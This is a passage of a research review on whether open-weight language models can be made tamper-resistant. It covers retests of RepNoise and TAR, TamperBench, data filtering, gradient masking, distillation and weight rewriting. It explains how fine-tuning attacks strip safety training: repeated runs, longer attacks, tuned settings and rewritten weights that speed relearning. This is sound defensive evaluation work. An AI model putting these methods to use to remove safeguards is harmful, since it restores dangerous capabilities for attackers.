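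Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing the harmful information altogether, as RepNoise tries to, is not enough to escape this limit. In their simplest counterexample, the input x is either +1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model's answer is a · x. A model released with a = 0 always answers 0, so its answers contain no information about the right one, but the input still contains everything the task requires. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², which has curvature 1. With a learning rate of 1, the factor (1 − rh)² is zero, and the attacker restores the full ability in a single step.

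A real model is far more complicated, but the same thing can happen on a smaller scale. The researchers took a small language model that had undergone unlearning and changed its weights without changing any of its outputs. Relearning the removed task then took 25 steps instead of 280. This was a single comparison, but both versions contained exactly the same information, so a difference in information can't explain the faster relearning.

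The argument applies equally to data filtering, which keeps dangerous material out of the training data. Removing information may still slow an attack in practice. To guarantee that it does, a developer would have to show that no training procedure within the attacker's budget makes fast progress from the released weights. Existing guarantees cover only particular kinds of training.

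## How do trained-in defences fare in independent tests?

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two of the best-known defences, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise tries to turn the model's internal states on harmful text into noise, and TAR trains the model against simulated attacks. The researchers chose these defences because the designers had clearly stated which attacks each should withstand and what would count as failure. They attacked the designers' released models using only fine-tuning, and small changes to the original tests were enough to break both defences.

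### The same attacks, run again

In the original RepNoise tests, the attack used its training examples in the same order every time, so repeating it gave an identical result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, changing nothing else. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, so the designers had reported their results correctly. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs was almost as harmful as an attack on a model with no defence.

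TAR also proved weaker than its designers had reported. They had found that, of three attacks on the biology version, two failed completely and one raised WMDP accuracy to about 45 percent. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each raised accuracy above 60 percent. The same model without TAR scores about 70 percent.

An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence for a defence. If one run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, then at least one of n runs succeeds with probability

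1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a defence stops seven in ten attempts, someone who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

Other small changes mattered as much. When the researchers replaced the designers' own training software with a widely used public package, RepNoise protected the model no better than having no defence, and attacks on TAR became more reliable. A minor change to the training schedule made an attack that had sometimes failed against TAR work consistently.

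The designers also reported an average that hid some of TAR's weakness. LoRA fine-tuning largely broke the defence, but only two of the 28 attacks in the average used it. Twenty were the same attack on the same data with different settings, so the average mostly measured resistance to one attack. Qi and colleagues argue that a security claim should rest on the worst case.

### What the defences had actually done

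The retests also suggest how TAR stopped the attacks that failed. In those attacks, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When they kept the first steps small enough to avoid this, the loss fell smoothly towards zero. If they are right, much of TAR's protection came from making early training unstable, as spectral deformation does deliberately, and an attacker who understands the instability can avoid it.

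Fine-tuning the TAR model on the harmless text that its designers wanted it to retain restored most of its WMDP biology accuracy. Harmless text could not have restored the hazardous knowledge if TAR had removed it, so TAR had not removed it. A RepNoise model largely resumed answering harmful questions after training on 100 harmless examples. Deeb and Roger had earlier found the same kind of recovery in models that had undergone unlearning.

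An early version of TAR revealed hazardous knowledge without any fine-tuning. It scored about 25 percent on WMDP's biology questions, no better than guessing, when the test compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. When the researchers put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full answers, it scored above 45 percent. A later version closed this gap but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. The TAR model also answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused, which a test limited to hazardous knowledge would miss.

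Qi and colleagues think methods such as RepNoise and TAR may still make attacks harder, or keep honest users from removing safeguards by accident, and they do not conclude that durable safeguards are impossible. They object to claims that go further than the tests. They compare the problem to rating household safes, where one common certificate means that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools. A developer could make a similarly narrow claim about a model. To support it, testers would have to design attacks against that particular defence, repeat them, and check several measures of safety and usefulness.

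### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

TamperBench, released by Hossain and colleagues in February 2026, applies many of these lessons on a larger scale. Its main experiment covers 21 open-weight models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence, such as TAR. The experiment includes nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate harmless fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident, six use harmful examples, and one leaves the weights alone but disturbs the model's internal states while it runs.

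A search program tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering. This made roughly 7,500 attempts in total, compared with perhaps a few dozen in a designer's own evaluation. An automated judge scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers kept the attempt with the highest average score among those where the model's result on a broad exam fell by no more than 10 percent of its original value.

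Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, answered 18 percent of the exam questions correctly, down from 59 percent. The exam is a fair proxy for other skills. When a model's exam score fell by a tenth or more, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming fell as much in 79 to 89 percent of cases.

All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 within that limit. For undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Each of the six kinds of malicious fine-tuning produced an average score between 0.76 and 0.84 across all the models, so an attacker would not have needed a particular method. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less.

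Most of the added defences made little difference. CRL, which extends the circuit-breaker method, reduced the average harm after accidental tampering from 0.35 to 0.26, but its worst case was 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR did better, cutting the worst case by 0.12. However, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the exam before any attack, while the undefended model scored 0.45. Of the 27 percentage points lost, 8 came from failing to follow the required answer format and the rest from wrong answers. The 10 percent limit applied to each model's own starting score, so an attack on TAR counted as successful if it kept the exam score above roughly 0.16. An attacker could get a far more capable model by starting from the undefended version.

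A released model might be a poor example of its defence, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. These included Booster, which trains a model so that harmful updates have less effect, and SDD, which aims to make harmful training ruin the model. On the two safety-trained models, four of the defences, including Booster and SDD, left average harmfulness after malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended model's score. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two further defences reduced the Llama models' exam scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, yet average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70.

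Larger models were no harder to alter than smaller ones in these tests. With one common attack, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and the eight-billion-weight version 0.81, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and its eight-billion-weight version 0.83. A second attack, tried only on the Qwen models, gave 0.88 and 0.89. The researchers call these runs preliminary. The larger models had no special defences, so the results don't show whether a defence would work better on a larger model.

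### Where trained-in defences do help

Booster and some of the other methods were designed for weaker attackers, such as customers of a fine-tuning service. Hossain and colleagues therefore added a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2 percent harmful. They also searched for the best settings of the defence, as they had for the attacks.

The tuned defences performed much better. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster lowered the score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama base model, tuning Booster lowered it from 0.56 to 0.41, and on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuning TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22. After tuning each defence, the researchers searched again for the attack settings that worked best against it, so these gains do not depend on an attacker failing to adapt. In five of six comparisons, tuning also reduced the defence's damage to general ability.

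A company that offers a fine-tuning service can impose this kind of limit, because it decides how long training runs and can screen the data. A defence like Booster could be worth having there, but its results ranged from 0.07 to 0.41, so the company would have to test it on its own model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the full-strength attack, and against that attack every version of these defences, tuned or not, ended at 0.82 or higher.

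### How long the protection lasts

Casper and colleagues compared developers' claims about their defences with the results of independent tests across the field. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of model, the most resistant last several hundred training steps. Ordinary safety training and unlearning last dozens of steps.

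These figures exaggerate the gap because they use different units. Each training step processes a batch of examples, so 10,000 examples in batches of 32 take only about 310 steps. For TAR, though, there is still a gap when both figures are in steps. According to Qi and colleagues, its designers claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, and attacks of 1,000 steps broke it in the retest. In the abstract of the version they later published, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

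The retests suggest that such gaps arise because a defence's designer tries a set of attacks and reports the results, while an outside tester who sees an attack fail has good reason to adjust it and try again. A real attacker has the same incentive.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide some of the evidence behind the estimate in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology, then tried eleven attacks on each resulting model, five using only prompts and six using tampering. Fine-tuning for 16 steps or fewer could undo leading unlearning methods.

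| Method | WMDP biology accuracy before attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality before attack, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

TAR again held out best by a wide margin, and again at a price that no developer would pay, since the model often struggled to write fluent sentences. The other seven methods ended between 57 and 71 percent. Che and colleagues also gave each method an overall score for what it had achieved before any attack:

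score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − accuracy from guessing).

A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on the hazardous subject and has lost no other ability. Circuit breakers scored 0.96, the best of the eight, and TAR scored 0.09. A developer who looked only at this score would choose circuit breakers, even though they lost nearly all their effect under attack.

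The simplest way to go beyond a designer's test is to run a longer attack. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences, including Vaccine, Booster and SDD, against the same harmful training for 3,375 steps. The researchers applied each defence to four models with seven or eight billion weights and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run.

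All 72 models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest rise was 0.02, so a rise alone doesn't mean that a defence failed. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the defences had almost no lasting effect. At the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model.

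One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.07. VAA trains a model to keep refusing when its weights shift slightly, focusing on the safety examples the model handles worst. But VAA, too, had reduced Zephyr's general accuracy before the attacks, from 0.66 to 0.43. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with a single collection of harmful examples, and they acknowledge that an even longer attack might have broken VAA.

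A survey of fifteen defences offers an explanation for the general pattern. Each defence assumes a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains for no more steps than the designer simulated. Once the model is released, nothing enforces those limits, and the attacker decides how long to train.

Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At those prices, multiplying the required steps by ten would discourage few attackers. Collecting suitable training data might be harder, but nobody yet knows how much of an obstacle that is.

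### Measuring the whole attack

Most evaluations test a model before an attack and once more at the end. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, object that this treats a model that stays safe for 400 steps the same as one that gives way at step 50, provided both end in the same state. Their framework pauses every 100 steps of a 500-step attack to measure safety and general ability. Safety is one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP biology, and ability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The overall score, which they call the tamper resistance integral, adds up the product of the two over the attack:

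TRI = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × ability(t) dt.

Here t is the point in the attack and T is its end. If the whole attack counts as one unit of time, the score lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose two models keep an ability of 0.6 throughout 500 steps of fine-tuning, while their safety drops suddenly from 0.75 to 0.35. The model whose safety drops at step 50 scores 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.23, and the one whose safety drops at step 400 scores 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.40. They would get the same result if tested only at the end.

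Multiplying safety by usefulness at each moment also gives a model no credit for being safe at one time and useful at another. A model that was perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then fully capable but completely unsafe for the second, would average 0.5 on each measure. The product of those averages is 0.25, but the integral of the moment-by-moment product is zero.

Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models this way. TAR came last with 0.145. Its average safety score was 0.92, equivalent to about 8 percent accuracy. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers. The top score, 0.358, went to Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering.

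That ranking shows a weakness of the measure. A model that never knew much biology gets a high safety score without resisting anything, so a defence is best judged by comparing the defended model with the same model undefended. TamperTest compares defended versions of Llama 3 with an undefended Llama 3.1, which is close but not identical. The best defended version scored 0.321 and the undefended model scored 0.316, a difference that means little with only 100 questions in each test.

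Averaging harmfulness over the whole attack can also hide its peak, which matters most because an attacker can save copies of the model during fine-tuning and keep the best one. In one of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, harmfulness peaked at 0.36, then fell to 0.24 as the model lost general ability. Testing only the final model would have understated the danger, as would averaging over the run. The full curves of harmfulness and general ability are more informative than either measure, especially alongside the curves for an undefended model under the same attack.

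The curves also have to cover a long enough attack. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a rule from earlier research on attacks against image classifiers and other systems. The tester doubles the length of the attack, and if its success increases, the original test was too short. The reasoning is that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Tests should cover more than fine-tuning, because Kuo and colleagues and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) both found that people can get harmful answers from defended models without fine-tuning them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing models at the level of prompts, internal states and weights before release. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have barely tested tamper-resistant models against other common modifications, such as compressing them or merging them with other models.

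No test can try every attack, but a few well-chosen ones may stand in for many. Che and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how well their eleven attacks worked across models, and that a model that resisted one attack tended to resist similar ones. Fine-tuning attacks usually recovered more of the suppressed knowledge than the best prompt attacks. Che and colleagues therefore recommend using them to test even closed models, just as engineers test a building under heavier loads than they expect it to bear.

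Developers have been slow to adopt malicious fine-tuning tests before release. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the leading open-weight models, they knew of only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests.

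## Does it help if a model never learned the dangerous material?

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Data filtering removes that material from the pretraining data, so the model never learns it. An attacker can undo ordinary safety training just by fine-tuning the model to respond differently, and ten examples can be enough. To undo data filtering, the attacker has to teach the model the subject, which means finding good teaching material and paying for the training.

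Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the data for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. The data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. For language models, the main evidence comes from models that researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit laboratory), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained from scratch in 2025.

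### Finding the documents to remove

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model ignorant of the hazardous biology that WMDP covers while leaving its other knowledge intact. Pretraining data contains hundreds of millions of documents, which is far too many for people to read, and running a large model over all of them would be expensive, so the researchers built a two-stage filter.

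The first stage was a word search. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the hazardous subject, and a program counted how many of those terms appeared in each pretraining document. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two and stayed in the data without further checks. A classifier then scored the rest, and the pipeline removed those above a set threshold. The classifier was a small language model that the researchers had trained on 198,184 labelled examples to tell the hazardous subject from ordinary biology and general text.

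Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that went into training the model, because the word search needs little computation and the classifier processes little text. It took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

Any filter will miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that a *Deep Ignorance* filter caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If a collection held 1,000 hazardous documents, such a filter would miss 20 of them and remove about 1,250 harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

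### How the filtered models held up

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document the word search had caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 percent of the main pretraining documents and 9.4 percent of those in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. For a third, they filtered the main phase the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, which removed only 5.0 percent of the documents there. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same amount.

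The unfiltered model scored about 50 percent on WMDP's biology questions. Guessing would score 25 percent, but the researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, so they made two harder versions of the test. The first left out every question that other models could answer from the choices alone. The second compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately, without showing it the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

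The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about the hazardous subject, across 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after pretraining, which were circuit breakers, either alone or strengthened by simulated attacks. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles soon undid the circuit breakers but didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

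This is a much better result than any trained-in defence has achieved, but the attack still took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding the training material would be a bigger obstacle than paying for more training steps. Producing the WMDP test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, so they suggest that good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Actually dangerous material might be even harder to collect. Their estimate depends on how good the material has to be, which nobody has measured.

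O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology by adding documents in which another language model had rewritten the hazardous material with errors. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false text in the style of biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

### Filtering words instead of documents

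A harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences, and a document-level filter has to keep or discard the whole document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead trained a classifier to mark individual tokens. They then either left the marked tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank.

The models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping knowledge of biology. Filtering tokens damaged biology knowledge less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. Token-filtered models with up to 1.8 billion weights scored near chance on two medical exams. They predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with 1/30 for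 document filtering.

Rathi and Radford also tested a common worry about filtering, that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had seen blanks in place of medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model only has to recognise that it hasn't seen a subject before, which is easier than judging whether a familiar subject is dangerous.

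### Confining the knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing is a way to deal with hazardous documents that a filter misses. The developer controls which part of the model learns from which data (*Gradient Routing*, 2024). The hazardous documents stay in the training data, but what the model learns from them goes into a small set of weights that the developer later deletes.

Shilov and colleagues, who worked in a research programme run by Anthropic, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They divide the weights into a large part to keep, θ_keep, and a small part to remove, θ_remove. Training then depends on the label of each document:

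- For hazardous text, training computes the gradients for both parts but sets the gradient for θ_keep to zero, so that only θ_remove changes.
- For text known to be harmless, the model runs with θ_remove set to zero, so that it learns to manage without those weights.
- For unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual and may change both parts.

At the end of training, the developer sets θ_remove to zero for good.

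The method can also isolate what a model learns from hazardous documents that nobody labelled. Once θ_remove has begun to specialise in a subject, further text on that subject mostly changes those same weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish stood in for the dangerous knowledge, and they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A model trained on filtered data would have learned from all of those tokens. After they deleted θ_remove, their model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount.

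They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used the method to remove its knowledge of biology. This slowed training on other subjects by 5 to 6 percent. The model needed fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology to predict biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A model trained on data strictly filtered to exclude biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed just as many. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 13 million.

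Selective gradient masking gives the developer two models for little more than it costs to train one. The developer could release the version without θ_remove and offer the full version to vetted researchers. But the evidence comes from very small models, and some of the resistance may arise because the model is slightly worse overall. By the later stages of the attack, it was relearning biology at the same pace as a lightly filtered model of the same general quality.

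### Copying an unlearned model

Filtering and gradient masking both require training a model from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues looked for a way to get similar protection starting from a model that has already been trained.

Researchers trained a small model that knew English and Korean to give the same outputs as a model that had never seen Korean. They also trained a second model from random weights to match the same outputs. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the model that had never seen Korean. When the researchers then fine-tuned them on Korean, the model that had once known the language relearned it quickly, while the second model took about as long as the one that had never seen it. An attacker can therefore get very different results from fine-tuning two models whose outputs were almost identical.

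Distillation means training a new model to copy an existing one's outputs, and developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues propose making a model unlearn the dangerous material, then distilling it into a new model. The first model's outputs no longer show the dangerous knowledge, so the new model never picks up what remains in the first model's weights.

Distilling into random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing the damage by distillation. They set the starting weights to

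θ = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to discard. At α = 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1 the old model is gone. With more damage, the repaired model resists relearning better, but the repair takes longer.

In tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, the method at its strongest setting matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the compute needed for retraining. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

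Lee and colleagues got weaker results on WMDP, using a Google model with two billion weights. Damage and repair made unlearning more durable in biology and cybersecurity, but the model's score on a general knowledge exam was 4.88 percent lower on average, and other defences offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining. A developer with more computing power could test this.

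### How much relearning does filtering require?

Further training can quickly undo filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that a document-filtered model with about one billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They then used some of the removed documents during pretraining, taking one step after every 50 ordinary steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the requirement to about 2.1 million tokens, with little change in how well the model predicted other text.

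In both studies below, the attack ends when the defended model predicts new text on the subject as well as an unfiltered model does.

| Work | Model and subject | Defence | Text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights, biology | Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Same | Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Same | Filtering out biology and related fields | 92 million tokens |
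| Shilov and colleagues | Same | Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion weights, medicine | Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Same | Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Same | Filtering tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Same | Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

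The two studies' figures for document filtering differ by a factor of more than 800. Some of this gap comes from how the researchers ran their attacks. Each training step in Shilov and colleagues' attack used 260,000 tokens of biology, more than Glarou and Jaggi needed for their entire attack on the filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the attack settings that worked fastest against each model. The studies also used different subjects and pretraining data. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, so some of the quick recovery in Glarou and Jaggi's study may have little to do with medical knowledge.

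Estimates of filtering's advantage over unlearning also vary. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, undoing filtering took about seven times as much text as undoing RMU. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, and undoing filtering that replaced medical tokens with blanks took 13 times as much. Filtering was harder to undo in every case, but nobody can yet say how much fine-tuning a filtered model will withstand without testing it.

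Even the best figure in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, two million tokens, is only about 0.01% of what they used for pretraining. Filtering won't delay an attacker for long if he can get that much good text on a subject.

### Where filtering doesn't reach

A filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, and combining them with filtering also made the models more resistant to some other attacks. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

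O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document can also read it, so the model may not add much. That is fair when the text states the answer, as it did in their test, but less reassuring when a reader would need help to understand or apply it. The same weakness could be useful in a closed model, because a company could keep a database of sensitive documents and open it only to trusted users.

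Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out material on an entire scientific or engineering field can make safeguards more durable, but filtering out toxic text or material on a narrow scientific topic doesn't. Two groups found that safety-trained models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts when toxic and otherwise harmful text had been filtered out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from one of these groups and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm.

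O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how precise the knowledge is. A technical fact appears in a small share of documents, and a model that has never seen it will struggle to produce it. Being abusive, or trying to comply with a harmful request, requires no particular facts. This hypothesis fits the results, but it doesn't explain the failures on narrow topics. Those may occur because models can work out things that no single training document states, so a model could infer the details of a narrow topic from material on the surrounding field.

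In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, because repairing a flaw in a program requires understanding it about as well as exploiting it does. Removing everything useful for attacks from a model's training data could therefore make it worse at programming and defense. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. The strongest results for filtering come from biology and medicine.

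Filtering can also fail in biology, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused a filter from an earlier model to remove harmful material, especially on biosecurity, and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. With the refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict, and the researchers concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

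The comparison is better evidence about halving the data than about removing it. A model can learn a subject from half the available text, especially if the other half repeats much of the same information. The two models also differed in other ways, so this was a weaker test than training the same model with and without the filter. Wallace and colleagues add that if halving the data did little to reduce the model's knowledge of biology, an attacker might gain little by putting the data back. Casper and colleagues take the result as a sign that how well filtering works depends heavily on how a developer does it. They complain that companies rarely publish enough detail for anyone to compare methods.

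### The same outputs from different weights

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the *Deep Ignorance* results. They gave the one-step example described earlier and also argued that a model's apparent resistance can depend on how its weights happen to be written down.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its output is f = ab. The pairs (1, 1) and (4, 1/4) both give an output of 1. We then train each pair towards a target of 2, using the loss ½(f − 2)² and a learning rate of 0.01. The gradient is (f − 2) · b for a and (f − 2) · a for b. Since f − 2 starts at −1 for both pairs, the first step adds 0.01b to a and 0.01a to b.

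The pair (1, 1) becomes (1.01, 1.01), and the output rises by about 0.020. The pair (4, 1/4) becomes (4.0025, 0.29), and the output rises by about 0.161, eight times as much. For small steps, the change in the output is proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second. An attacker who receives the model as (1, 1) can rewrite it as (4, 1/4) before training. A defender can do the reverse and release a model in a form that learns slowly.

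Large language models can be rewritten in a similar way, without any training or extra data. Rosati and colleagues did this to two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, one unfiltered and one with the strong filter. They then fine-tuned each version on biology questions for 293 steps and tested it on 100 held-out questions.

| Model | Form of the weights | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
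|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | As released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | Rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | Rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rewriting the filtered model's weights made its training accuracy match the unfiltered model's. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights so that it learned slowly made it look more resistant than the filtered model as released. A developer could therefore mistake resistance that comes from how the weights happen to be set for an effect of filtering, or present it as one.

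In the introduction, Rosati and colleagues say that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because they sped up the filtered model but never tried to speed up the unfiltered one. An attacker would use the fastest form of whichever model he had, so a fair test would compare both models at their fastest. The unfiltered model might again be faster in that test.

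The results on the held-out questions are also less dramatic than those on the training questions. A model can improve on training questions by memorising the answers, whereas held-out questions test whether it can answer new ones. On the held-out questions, rewriting reduced the filtered model's disadvantage from 14.7 percentage points to 6.0. With three runs per setting and only 100 questions, the remaining gap could be chance or a real effect of filtering. These were also ordinary WMDP questions, on which choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, so some of the improvement in every version may come from learning test-taking shortcuts.

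All twelve runs used the same attack budget and learning rate. In the two-weight example, raising the learning rate eightfold would have given the pair (1, 1) much the same first step as the pair (4, 1/4). An attacker might also have achieved some of what rewriting did on the real model by tuning the settings. Each run lasted 293 steps, a small fraction of the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues used. The experiment doesn't show what rewriting would do over an attack of that length, or on the harder versions of WMDP.

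Rosati and colleagues found that the order of the training data matters too. They gave a model with 160 million weights a fixed amount of training on one task and varied when it received that training. The later it came, the less fine-tuning the model tended to need to recover the task. Two models trained on the same data can therefore relearn part of it at different speeds, which is another reason not to attribute every difference in speed to what a filter removed.

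In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues return to the narrower claim that removing information may slow an attack but isn't guaranteed to. The evidence supports this claim. Several groups, working with different models and subjects, have found that filtering slows relearning more than unlearning does, but their experiments started from the weights as released. Until researchers repeat them with an attacker who can alter the weights before retraining, the figures are best read as upper limits on how long the protection lasts.

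O'Brien and colleagues appear not to have replied publicly as of early December 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still counts filtering among the most durable defences available, but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

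## Can attacks be prevented by restricting access to the weights?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can keep training it until a built-in defence fails. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, attackers can fine-tune the model only through the company's service or by stealing the weights. Rivals can also train their own models on its answers without access to the weights.

### What a fine-tuning service can control

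A company that fine-tunes its model for customers can reject their data, change how the training runs, and test or repair the tuned model. The tuned model stays on the company's servers, so a customer who removes its refusals still has to get past any filters on requests and answers.

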